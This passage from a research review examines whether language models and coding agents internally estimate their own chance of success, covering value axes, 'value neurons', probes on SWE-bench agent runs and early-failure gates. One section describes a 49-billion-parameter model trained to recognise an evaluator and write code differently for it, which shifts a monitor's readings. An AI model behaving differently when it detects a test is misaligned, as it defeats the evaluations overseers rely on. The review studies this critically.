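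One could defend the axis here. After training, "grapefruit" is the successful choice, so an estimate of success should rise when the model makes it. That defence does not extend to programming. When 20 of these models had to use their favoured word in the names of functions and variables, they wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as if someone had steered them upward. Control words had no such effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote more when they had to use it. Calling a variable "grapefruit" does not make a program more likely to work. If the word raised the reading, then the reading followed what training had rewarded and not the task at hand. (The researchers inferred this from the style of the programs, which is indirect evidence.)

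Jiang and colleagues think that a different direction represents approval. They built a "boundary" axis by comparing the paragraph after the discovery with the paragraph in which the discovery happened, before any +1. After DPO, the boundary axis's reading for the favoured word rose both in the user's list and in the model's response, whereas the value axis hardly changed for the word in the user's list (19.3% to 20.2%). Raising the boundary axis on a listed word also made the unmodified model choose that word 44.1% of the time instead of 37.7%, while raising the value axis did not make it choose the word more often. The value axis therefore seems to respond to what the assistant itself is writing, rather than to how desirable a word is wherever it appears, which fits their view that it concerns the assistant's own course.

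Even so, learned approval has a moderate effect on it. In most trials some other word had the highest reading, although the models almost always chose the favoured one.

The axis's readings on real user prompts fit expected approval at least as well as expected success. Among 57,432 prompts from the website Chatbot Arena, those with the lowest readings included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a synopsis of Swan Lake, while those with the highest asked for facts from a supplied text in a strict format. A synopsis of Swan Lake is not hard to write, but it is harder to say what would make one perfect, and any answer about Taiwan can displease someone. The same axis showed almost no such pattern in the base model, before it was trained as an assistant.

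Jiang and colleagues found a similar result in a larger model, a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron that other researchers had trained to recognise a fictional company, Wood Labs, as an evaluator and to write code differently for it. They built a value axis for this model and found that mentioning Wood Labs in the system prompt raised the reading before a coding question by about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with a prompt about ordinary deployment. The model may associate evaluation with reward, or it may represent more clearly what an evaluator wants. Either way, a monitor that used this axis would rate the same task as more promising when the model treated it as a test.

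### Predicting value from 1% of the coordinates

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, avoid the user's approval by starting from whether the final answer is correct. Their reason for expecting value in a language model comes from an idealised form of reinforcement learning, in which the best policy π satisfies

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

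where Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and the temperature τ sets how random the choices are. A model that chooses well may thus carry information about value. The formula also shows why it might not. Adding the same amount to every Q adds that amount to V, and the probabilities stay as they were. A system can know which action is best without any estimate of how good its situation is. Xu and colleagues offer the argument as motivation and not as proof.

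They trained a small neural network to predict value from the hidden state at one layer. Training minimised the sum of squared temporal-difference errors, which pushed each prediction towards the next one and the last prediction towards the actual outcome. They then ranked the entries of the hidden state by the size of the network's weights on them, and discarded the lowest-ranked entries in stages.

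Xu and colleagues found that a network predicting success from a language model's hidden states worked about as well after they removed 99% of the entries. In their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this left 51 of 5,120 entries. The result held for mathematics, science questions, coding and instruction-following, in models from 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers call the remaining entries "value neurons", by analogy with brain cells that respond to the worth of a stimulus.

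They conclude that the information is concentrated in these few entries, but the experiment supports only the claim that a few are enough. If hundreds of entries reflected the length of the question, any few of them would be enough. In principle, a single number can hold all the information about success in the hidden state, so it isn't surprising that a small set is enough.

Most of these readings came from layers 2 to 4, before the model had written anything, so the predictions could only be based on the question. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better on both benchmarks. The value neurons' results are also from the best level of pruning, which gives them a small advantage. At the last token of a response, the AUROC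 was mostly above 0.8, again pooled across questions.

### Setting the value neurons to zero

Xu and colleagues picked these entries with a network trained on MATH problems. They then set the top 1% to zero in layer 2 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, to test whether the model relies on these entries.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
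|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC | Science questions | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2 | 24.2 |

Setting a random 1% of neurons to zero hardly affected performance on MATH500. The researchers infer that the value neurons may be specific to reward, because zeroing them impaired reasoning but not recall.

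Differences in answer length could produce the same contrast. If the damage added a 0.2% chance of a fatal error at each token, a 300-token solution would survive about 55% of the time (0.998³⁰⁰) and a five-token answer about 99% of the time. Accuracy would then fall sharply in mathematics and barely change in factual recall, even if the damage had nothing to do with value. The comparison with factual recall also covers only layer 2, where the treatment had the mildest effect. In layers 3 and 5, the same treatment reduced accuracy on MATH500 to 13.6% and 1.2%.

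Xu and colleagues concede two other possible confounds. One is that networks trained on different sets of responses might select different entries. The other is that the selected entries overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Suppose an entry usually lies between 48 and 52, depending on the question. The variation within that range carries the information, but setting the entry to zero moves it by about 50 and gives later layers an input unlike any in training. Performance may collapse because of the size of the change rather than the loss of information. Replacing the entry with its average, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their erasure experiments, would be a fairer test.

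Large activations might also explain why the same entries appear in related models. The top 1% for the original Qwen2.5-7B and for a version trained by reinforcement learning share about 44% of their entries, far more than chance, but a model's largest entries could well remain the largest after further training.

Xu and colleagues tested several known kinds of unusually large activations and weights. Zeroing the most damaging kind lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons, so the known kinds of large activations do not fully explain the value neurons' effect. But *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes small sets of "keystone neurons" whose removal makes a language model collapse, while removing the same number of random or high-norm neurons does much less harm. A small, unusual set of neurons can therefore be indispensable for reasons unrelated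 to reward. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and thank Nell Watson for an independent preregistered replication that improved their understanding of the results.

### Estimating the error at each step

Their second kind of entry, "dopamine neurons", is supposed to follow temporal-difference errors. To estimate those errors, the researchers split each response into paragraphs and had the model continue several times from each boundary. The share of continuations that ended in a correct answer estimates the value at that boundary, and the change in value from one boundary to the next estimates the temporal-difference error. If eight of ten continuations succeed before a paragraph and three of ten after it, the paragraph's error is −0.5.

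This is the most direct measurement of a setback so far, because it shows that a particular paragraph lowered the model's own chance of success. But it is noisy. If the true chance were one half throughout, two neighbouring estimates, each based on eight continuations, would still differ by more than 0.3 about 21% of the time. Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs with an estimated change above 0.3 for both training and testing, so their results provide little evidence about the ordinary steps that make up most of a solution.

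A small network learned to predict these errors from the average hidden state of each paragraph. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors was 0.281, averaged over all layers. As with value, most entries of the hidden state could be removed without making the predictions much worse. In examples the researchers plot, entry 1,517 in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The researchers chose these examples, so the modest correlation is a better guide to the signal's reliability.

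The method is limited as evidence of monitoring because, before averaging, the researchers standardised each entry using its mean and spread over the whole response. The reading for the third paragraph therefore depends partly on the tenth, which the model had not yet written.

The signal was useful for choosing between continuations. At each boundary, the model wrote four candidates and the program kept the one the network rated highest. Averaged over three models, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice and 67.3% when the model rated the candidates itself. All four candidates continue the same solution, so this gain can't come from recognising hard questions. This is the study's best sign that hidden states reflect how a particular attempt is going.

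### Whose success, and when

| | Value axis | Value neurons | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome behind the labels | +1 from a user | Correct final answer | Change in the share of correct continuations |
| Main point of reading | Throughout a response | Before the response | Each paragraph |
| Evidence of updating | Drop before self-correction | Little | Correlation with estimated setbacks |
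| Source of the errors | Inserted bugs; Qwen's own solutions | The model's own | The model's own |

Jiang and colleagues found a signal that changes during a solution and affects behaviour, but they did not independently measure whether the chance of success had changed. Xu and colleagues measured this but did no steering. Combining the approaches by reading the value axis at paragraph boundaries with known success rates would show whether the dips before "Wait" coincide with real drops in the chance of success.

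It is also unclear whose success the axis represents. In the guessing game, Qwen only read about a player that Claude had written, and learned nothing itself. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) raises a related problem for claims that language models have states that function like pleasure and pain. Such states could instead be attributions to a character, or judgements that something is good, and have no bearing on how the model itself is faring. Williams cites an Anthropic study in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same emotion representations for the assistant, the user and characters in stories. Outcome-monitoring doesn't require pleasure, but the estimate must be about the model's own course of action.

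### A related axis and a stricter test

No published experiment repeats the value-axis study exactly, but Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found a similar direction with a different method in *How's it going?*. They used reinforcement learning to train models to walk through a maze of emoji, with a reward for stepping on a ruler and a penalty for stepping on a card index. The directions for rewarded and punished moves were nearly opposite. Steering towards punishment caused backtracking, doubt and refusals on unrelated tasks, even in models that had not been trained on the maze. In maze-trained models, values along this axis were also higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in mathematics and general knowledge, even among answers given with similar confidence. This goes further than the AIME result, which labelled answers by the model's own verdict rather than by whether they were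 correct, though differences between questions could still contribute to the gap.

They call it a functional welfare axis, meaning that it reflects how well things are going for the model's goals. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* objects that the axis combines registering a failure with reacting badly to it. Raising it to calm a model might also impair the model's ability to detect that it was failing.

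Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested what a direction of this kind represents, mainly in Qwen3-4B. In their text maze, an unavoidable wind carries the agent to a tile worth +15 or −15 points. The environment announces this three steps ahead in half of the runs, and reports the change in score afterwards in all of them. The researchers fitted a direction to separate good from bad outcomes after the wind.

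The direction did not depend much on wording. Fitted on scores given as numbers, it kept at least 87% of its lead over chance on scores given in sentences. But a direction fitted on announced runs had an AUROC of 0.830 there and only 0.580 on unannounced ones, so the share of its lead that it kept was

(0.580 − 0.5) / (0.830 − 0.5) ≈ 0.24

In three other models, the share was between 0.30 and 0.55. Replacing the old announcement in a stored transcript with its opposite reversed the average reading, but replacing the report of where the agent had landed had little effect.

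The direction behaves more like a record of good or bad news in the text than like value or temporal-difference error. Value concerns future rewards, so points already received should not affect it, but they did affect the direction. A temporal-difference error should be largest when the wind is a surprise, but the direction separated outcomes less well in those runs. Training on maze rewards brought the direction closer to value, raising its share of the explained variation in remaining reward from 3% to 38%. It still depended on the announcement, but less strongly.

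Li and colleagues also compared adding the direction with removing it. Adding it at its natural strength changed 3.8% of the agent's moves, while random directions changed at most 1%. A bad announcement alone changed about 41% of moves, and removing the direction only reduced the difference between good and bad runs from 0.313 to 0.303. Adding the direction therefore affected the model's behavior, but the model hardly relied on it at that layer for its usual response to announcements. Removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference by 2% before maze training and 19% after. Jiang and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along the value axis but didn't remove it, so the model's usual backtracking may depend on something else.

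## Agents at work on long tasks

A coding agent may take fifty steps or more before it submits its work. An agent that tracks how likely it is to succeed could go back after a mistake, while a model that has just given a wrong trivia answer has usually finished. Outcome-monitoring would therefore matter most on long tasks, but it is also hardest to study there because it is often unclear which step was the error.

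### What counts as an error in a long run

To find where a run failed, a person or a language model usually reads the log and marks the first mistake. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these labels fall on the steps where runs actually go wrong. The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and had up to 100 steps for each task. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass.

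For each of 47 failed runs, the researchers rebuilt the agent's working environment as it had been at many points in the run. From each point, they let the agent continue several times with fresh random choices and counted how often it solved the task, which gives a direct estimate of value at that point. They used about 331 continuations per run.

Four OpenAI models then marked the first mistake in each run. Of their 162 labels, 107 (66%) fell on steps where the measured chance of success did not drop. Forty-three labels, including some of those 107, came after the point where the researchers could be confident that the chance was already below 15%. Only seven labels fell on the step with the largest drop.

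The 66% is a rough figure. If a step lowers the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.3, 16 continuations on each side of it will show no drop about a third of the time. Large drops are harder to miss, though, and only 4 of the 95 distinct steps the models labelled showed a drop of 0.2 or more. A human annotator did somewhat better, but 5 of the 10 human labels tested also showed no drop. The two newest models each found a "first mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs.

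The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through a run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The step was usually unremarkable. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and settled on the wrong class. Nine of 32 continuations from before that step succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it. Nothing had failed yet, and a reader of the log would probably have marked a later step, when the agent wrote the wrong idea into the code.

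In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for even half of the loss. Shen and colleagues call this erosion. Asking for "the" mistake in such a run is a bad question, and in simulations their own method found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. (Part of the loss is also just lost time, since a continuation from step 60 had only 40 steps left.)

The results of Shen and colleagues matter for anyone who trains a probe on labelled mistakes, although they did not read hidden states themselves. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to find the labelled step in transcripts of failed runs. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe found it in 47.6% of the shorter transcripts, and the best prompting method found it in 14.3%. Zheng and colleagues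 conclude that the models contain information that is missing from their answers. But the probe had been trained on labelled examples, and a larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reached 52.4% when prompted. The models were also reading other agents' transcripts, so the mistakes were not their own. If the labels resemble those Shen and colleagues tested, the probe may have learned what looks like a mistake to a reader rather than what lowers the chance of success.

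### Decoding the state of a program

One way to avoid the labelling problem is to judge the program instead of the agent's steps, since the program can be checked against a test suite at any moment. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, collected 22,714 runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. Each model made up to ten attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set that includes several programming languages. The median run had 52 steps and two edits.

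After every edit, the researchers saved the program and checked four properties:

- **Well-formedness:** the program parses or compiles.
- **Full correctness:** it passes the benchmark's tests for the task.
- **Partial correctness:** it fails fewer tests than the original program did.
- **Regression:** it fails a test that the original program passed.

The researchers then gave each token the agent wrote the labels that applied to the program at that moment. They trained linear probes on hidden states from five of the 40 layers and tested them on tasks that were not in the training data. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

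| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 0.571 | 0.587 | 0.779 | 0.737 |
| Full correctness | 0.727 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.832 |
| Partial correctness | 0.708 | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.841 |
| Regression | 0.678 | 0.721 | 0.745 | 0.792 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. Without retraining, the probes for full correctness scored 0.65 to 0.67 for Laguna and 0.77 to 0.78 for Qwen on the other benchmark. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, except for well-formedness. Well-formedness was hard to decode on SWE-bench Verified, where over 92% of the labels were positive, so the probe had few broken programs to learn from.

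Silva and colleagues conclude that the models maintain an internal representation of the program and update it as they work. The scores fit that conclusion, but a probe could also score well simply by detecting whether the agent has made an edit. Before the first edit, the program is still the original one, which fails the tests for the task and can't yet have fixed or broken any, so three of the four labels are constant until the agent edits something.

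Suppose 40% of the tokens come before the first edit, and half of the remaining tokens belong to a program that passes. Of every 100 tokens, 30 then have the label "passes" and 70 have the label "fails". A score that reflects only whether the agent has edited anything ranks each passing token above the 40 early tokens and ties it with the other 30 failing ones. Its AUROC is

(40 + 15) / 70 ≈ 0.79

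which is within the range of the scores in the table. The transfer between benchmarks doesn't rule this out, since agents explore first and edit later on both. Comparing only tokens written after an edit, among runs at the same task, would be a fairer test.

### Predicting the program 25 steps ahead

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the program some number of steps later. They used runs of at least 50 steps and left out the last 50 steps of each, so that every prediction distance covered the same tokens. For Laguna, the AUROC for full correctness was:

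| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.77 | about 0.82 |
| 25 | about 0.55 | about 0.65 |
| 50 | about 0.52 | about 0.60 |

The paper calls the distance over which prediction works the "latent programming horizon", estimates it at about 25 steps, and describes the result as anticipating edits the agent has not yet made. If that is right, an agent's hidden states contain something close to a forecast of its own success.

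But the agents seldom edited their programs. Laguna averaged about three edits per run on SWE-bench Verified, where its median run had 55 steps, so the program often stayed the same for ten steps. A probe that detects only the current program's status will also predict its status ten steps later if no edit comes between. That would explain why the score starts high and falls with distance. Information about the task's difficulty, which doesn't fade, could explain the weak signal that remains at 50 steps. To show that the hidden states anticipate an edit, the researchers would have to score only the cases in which an edit occurs before the target step, again within the same task.

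Silva and colleagues acknowledge that decoding a property doesn't show that the agent uses it, and they leave steering to later work. Agents' behaviour gives some reason to doubt that they use it. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that coding agents often continue for many steps after reaching a patch that passes the benchmark's tests, and that 1–8% of the runs that reach such a patch end with a broken one. An agent that was tracking its success closely might have stopped sooner. But agents can't see those tests, so an agent that is fairly confident may still be right to check.

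### Stopping runs that will probably fail

Predicting that a run will fail can save computation even if the agent doesn't use the prediction. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, tried this with three small models on two kinds of task. In TextCraft, the agent must follow multi-stage recipes to make an item. In WebShop, it must find and buy a product that matches a request. Each model had 800 runs on each kind of task. After each round of interaction, a linear probe used the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the run would fail.

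On TextCraft, the AUROC after a single round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.591, reached 0.896 by the third round and stayed above 0.92 afterwards. Llama-3.2-3B was near chance on WebShop for the first two rounds.

Ruan and colleagues then placed a gate at each of the first six rounds to stop a run if the probe's score was too high. False alarms accumulate across gates, so two gates that each let through 98% of the runs that would have succeeded may together let through only 96%. The researchers therefore searched for a set of thresholds that kept the overall share of these runs above a target. The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved with targets of 90% and 95%.

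| Task | Model | Saved at 90% (%) | Saved at 95% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9 | 41.5 |

On a third set of tasks, simulated household chores in ALFWorld, the savings at 95% were only 10.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. The smaller model had few successful runs for setting thresholds, so the gates rarely stopped anything.

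Ruan and colleagues compared the probes with a monitor that used visible behaviour, such as token probabilities, response length and the number of earlier error messages. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, that monitor saved 9.9% of tokens at the 95% target and the probe saved 41.6%. But the behavioural monitor had no information about the task, while the hidden states encode the task's wording, so the probe may have been better at recognising hard tasks.

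That is a natural explanation for a score of 0.86 after one round. It explains the rise from 0.591 to 0.896 less well, because the task doesn't change during a run. By the third round the probe was probably detecting something about the attempt, though the set of unfinished runs also changes from round to round. Ruan and colleagues had four or eight attempts at every task and could have compared them within each task, but they report only pooled scores.

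Probes have looked weaker on single actions. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested whether probes could predict that an agent's next tool call would be wrong, using three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Under ordinary conditions, the probes scored 0.62 to 0.70, while the average uncertainty of the output tokens scored 0.72 to 0.80. The comparison favours token uncertainty, which was measured over the call itself, whereas the probes used the hidden state just before it. In one adversarial condition, token uncertainty stayed at 0.758 on Qwen2.5-14B, but the probe fell to 0.431, which means it tended to rank wrong calls as slightly safer than right ones.

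### Attempts at the same coding task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reused the runs that Silva and colleagues had collected on SWE-bench Verified, in which each model attempted each of 500 tasks ten times. They tested whether a probe could predict, early in a run, which of a model's attempts at the same task would succeed.

Linear probes were trained on the last token at four layers, with the runs cut after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Averaged over these settings, the within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. After correction for the number of tests, one Qwen setting, at 0.551, was statistically significant, and no Laguna setting was.

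The probes worked, scoring 1.000 when the researchers planted a feature that gave away the outcome. They also recovered how long the run had been going, explaining up to 98% of the variation, and identified the repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. Run length and repository help predict which tasks are hard, but they don't help compare two attempts at the same turn. In Laguna's runs, three simple measures of length beat the best probe by 0.029 to 0.093 in the pooled comparison, but scored only 0.502 to 0.503 within tasks.

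How large an effect could the study have missed? For Laguna, 142 tasks had both successes and failures after the researchers removed very long runs, and the standard error of the within-task AUROC was 0.0193. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect can then find scores from about

0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 ≈ 0.554

upwards. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore rule out early signals of roughly that size or larger, but not one of 0.53.

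To see what an AUROC of 0.554 means, suppose that by turn 10, half of the attempts at a task have a 60% chance of success and the other half have a 40% chance. A perfect estimate of those chances would have an AUROC of only 0.60, because many promising attempts still fail and many unpromising ones succeed. If the chances were 55% and 45%, a perfect estimate would score 0.55, just below what the test could reliably detect. So either the attempts' chances of success had hardly diverged by turn 10, or they had and a linear probe at those positions couldn't detect the difference.

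Shen and colleagues' restart experiments offer some evidence on this from a related model on the same benchmark. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through a failed run. Runs averaged about 61 steps, which would put the drop near step 17, after the last of the early probes. But in 30 of the 47 failed runs, there was an early step, on average step 7, where the estimated success rate was already at least 10 percentage points higher for restarting than for continuing. Some attempts had apparently become less likely to succeed by then, although choosing the first step with a large estimated gap exaggerates the gap. When the researchers restarted these runs, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued.

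The signal gets stronger later in the run, at least in the visible text. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also analysed runs by Llama-3 models, using features such as message lengths, error words and repetition. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. At ten turns, it was higher for the weaker 8-billion-parameter model (0.636) than for the 405-billion-parameter model (0.569). Across 17 models on another benchmark, it ranged from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Weaker agents may fail in more obvious ways, such as by repeating a command that doesn't work. For the runs from Silva and colleagues, the same kind of features scored 0.656 once the whole run was available.

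None of these later scores came from hidden states, so they don't show that a probe would find more at turn 40 than at turn 10.

### What the null result refutes

The result means that a high pooled score for early failure prediction in these two models does not show that their hidden states encode how a particular attempt is going. Bulut found the same for mathematical reasoning. The result also makes the simple explanations of the other scores more plausible, because the hidden states contain so much information about the repository and the stage of the run.

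The result from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues doesn't refute the main claim by Silva and colleagues. They tested different things: Silva and colleagues tested whether the current program passes its tests, at every point in the run, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether the final program would pass, at turns 1 to 10. An agent could represent the current program accurately without representing how the run will end. All attempts at a task also share the same program before the first edit, so a within-task test can't find a difference in program state at that stage.

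The claim about future edits is more open to doubt. If hidden states predicted the outcome of edits 25 steps away, we would expect them to help at least a little to tell attempts apart at turn 10. But the two tests differ in their targets and in the positions they cover, and a forecast of the next edit might not predict how a run ends if several more edits follow. Nobody has shown that, within a task, hidden states predict the outcomes of future edits.

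The savings in TextCraft and WebShop are also still valid, since an agent can save tokens by recognising hopeless tasks. But this may not help it solve more tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed Laguna's runs with a fixed token budget and found that an early monitor would need a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 before stopping runs increased the number of solved tasks. Deciding which tasks to attempt was much more useful. They didn't test the probes from Ruan and colleagues on the original TextCraft and WebShop runs, so how well those probes would work within a task is unknown.

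### A more decisive experiment

To find out whether an agent registers its own setbacks, researchers would need repeated runs of the same task, a setback the agent isn't told about, hidden states from before and after the setback, and a record of what the agent does next. Each existing study has some of these.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) studies how agents behave after a tool call goes wrong. Six models used tools to work on 24 tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and in most trials one tool call was faulty. In some trials the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, and in others it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number altered by 20 to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no fault. Kraishan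 also recorded whether the agent's next action changed and whether the agent recovered. Repeated runs are necessary because two runs of the same task without faults ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a single bad ending after a fault is weak evidence that the fault caused it.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) applied probes to the hidden states of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B just after the first tool result, before the agent resumed writing. The probes distinguished correct results from corrupted ones, even though the agent went on to accept both. This comes close to an error signal that doesn't show in the agent's behaviour. But the correct and corrupted results contained different values, so the probes may have detected an odd-looking number without any change in the model's estimate of success.

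Researchers could distinguish those possibilities by separately varying whether the agent receives an error message and whether the event hurts its chances of completing the task.

| Event | Estimate of success | Detector of error messages | Detector of odd values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value that spoils the task | Falls | No change | Rises |
| Wrong value that makes no difference | Little change | No change | Rises |
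| Error message for a tool the task needs | Falls | Rises | No change |
| Timeout that a second try would fix | Little change | Rises | No change |

A setback that isn't stated outright must still leave some evidence in the text, such as a total that no longer matches its parts, because identical text would produce identical hidden states. The researchers should also train the probe on other tasks and freeze it before the test. To measure how much the setback actually changes the chance of success, they should continue each run many times, as Shen and colleagues did.

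All of these setbacks come from the experimenter. To study self-generated errors, researchers could start just before a steep drop, like the file search in the Matplotlib task, and let the agent continue 50 times. Only some continuations would take the wrong turn. All would share the task, the repository, the step number and everything written up to that point, so none of these could explain a difference in the hidden states afterwards. If the reading fell after the wrong turn, and fell more where further continuations showed a larger loss, that would be good evidence that it tracks the agent's own prospects. A flat reading would also be informative, because an agent may not detect that it has gone wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that coding agents build on broken assumptions and cannot detect that they have done so.

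A probe on the first token after a setback could be too early to detect the model's response to it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) describes an account in which the model frequently rereads its goal in the task description, compares it with the progress visible in the text, and pursues what remains. Such a model may hold no running estimate, and would register a setback only when it next made the comparison. The comparison might also concern only how much work is left, which can stay the same when the chance of finishing it falls sharply.

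Finally, the agent's next action shows whether it changes course when the reading falls, which it may not. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) decoded whether each step was succeeding in agents built on Llama2-7B, yet the agents often continued along a failing path after leaving the right one. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) found that the value of possible actions could be decoded from agents' hidden states even when the agents chose a worse action. In the proposed experiment, the most useful comparison would be between continuations with the same measured chance of success but different readings. If agents with lower readings more often reread a file, ran a check or dropped their plan, that would be consistent with the signal guiding their actions.

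## Interventions on error signals

Outcome monitoring requires a signal that affects the model's later choices. Two interventions described earlier had such effects. Copying the hidden state after an answer changed Gemma's verdict on that answer, and steering along the value axis changed how often Qwen3-8B corrected itself.

Changing an error signal might lower a model's stated confidence, make it stop and check its work, or lead it to the correct answer. Most studies measure only one or two of these effects, which don't always occur together. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B is asked how much milk 52 cows produce in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It correctly works out 260 litres a day, but then multiplies by 30 instead of 7, missing the correct answer of 1,820 litres, and rates its confidence at 5 out of 5. After an intervention, the model could express doubt and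 carry on, or check its work and multiply by 30 again. Monitoring requires an effect on what the model does next, such as checking, but the check doesn't have to succeed.

### The evidence for a hidden error signal

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal in written-out reasoning is "diagnostic, not causal". They trained a linear probe on the last token of one complete solution to each of 100 MATH problems. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five sampled answers and 0.674 for verbal confidence.

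Scores on new problems were lower for other models: 0.724 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.811 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.852 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The paper's highest figure, 0.977 for Qwen2.5-72B, comes from cross-validation on the 100 training problems, using the layer that scored best there. That procedure can overstate performance on new problems. It gave 0.918 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 0.724 on new problems. The 72-billion-parameter model also solved only 33% of its problems, while the 14-billion-parameter model solved 65%. Many of the larger model's failures may therefore be solutions that were cut off or badly formatted.

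A probe on the first reasoning step of Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.787, while a classifier that counted the words in that step scored 0.590. The paper reports that the first-step probe reached 98% of the performance on the full solution, but that comparison used 89 problems, on which the full solution scored 0.800. On a larger sample, the full solution scored 0.953. Compared with that score, the first step has only 63% of the full solution's lead over chance.

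The paper treats the gap between 0.787 and 0.590 as information that the model conceals. However, the word counter used only the first step, while the hidden state also reflects the question, which can be hard even when the first step looks ordinary. Word counts also miss much of the content of a mathematical argument.

Average stated confidence was 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. In 65% of the wrong solutions, the model gave a rating of at least 4 while the probe estimated a greater than 50% chance of error. This shows that the ratings were a poor guide to correctness, but it doesn't show deliberate concealment. In the milk problem, the probe estimated a 93% chance of error, and a reader who knows that a week has seven days can find the mistake in the text.

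The researchers also sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They report *d*, the difference between the average probe scores in standard deviations. If the two sets of scores are roughly normal with equal variance, the AUROC is approximately Φ(*d*/√2).

| Model | Problems with both outcomes | *d* | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
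| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

Three of the five models show a moderate signal about the attempt itself. The range for *d* in the paper's text, 0.55 to 0.83, leaves out the 14-billion-parameter model. The negative value for the reasoning model could easily be chance (p = 0.447).

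### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to improve accuracy in four ways, on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Two of these left the signal alone.

In the first, the model wrote several solutions and the probe picked the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions from the smaller model, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. With the larger model, the probe's accuracy was 70%, slightly below that of a random pick. This tests how well the probe ranks attempts at the same problem, not whether the model uses the signal. Given the within-problem gaps, we would expect a modest result.

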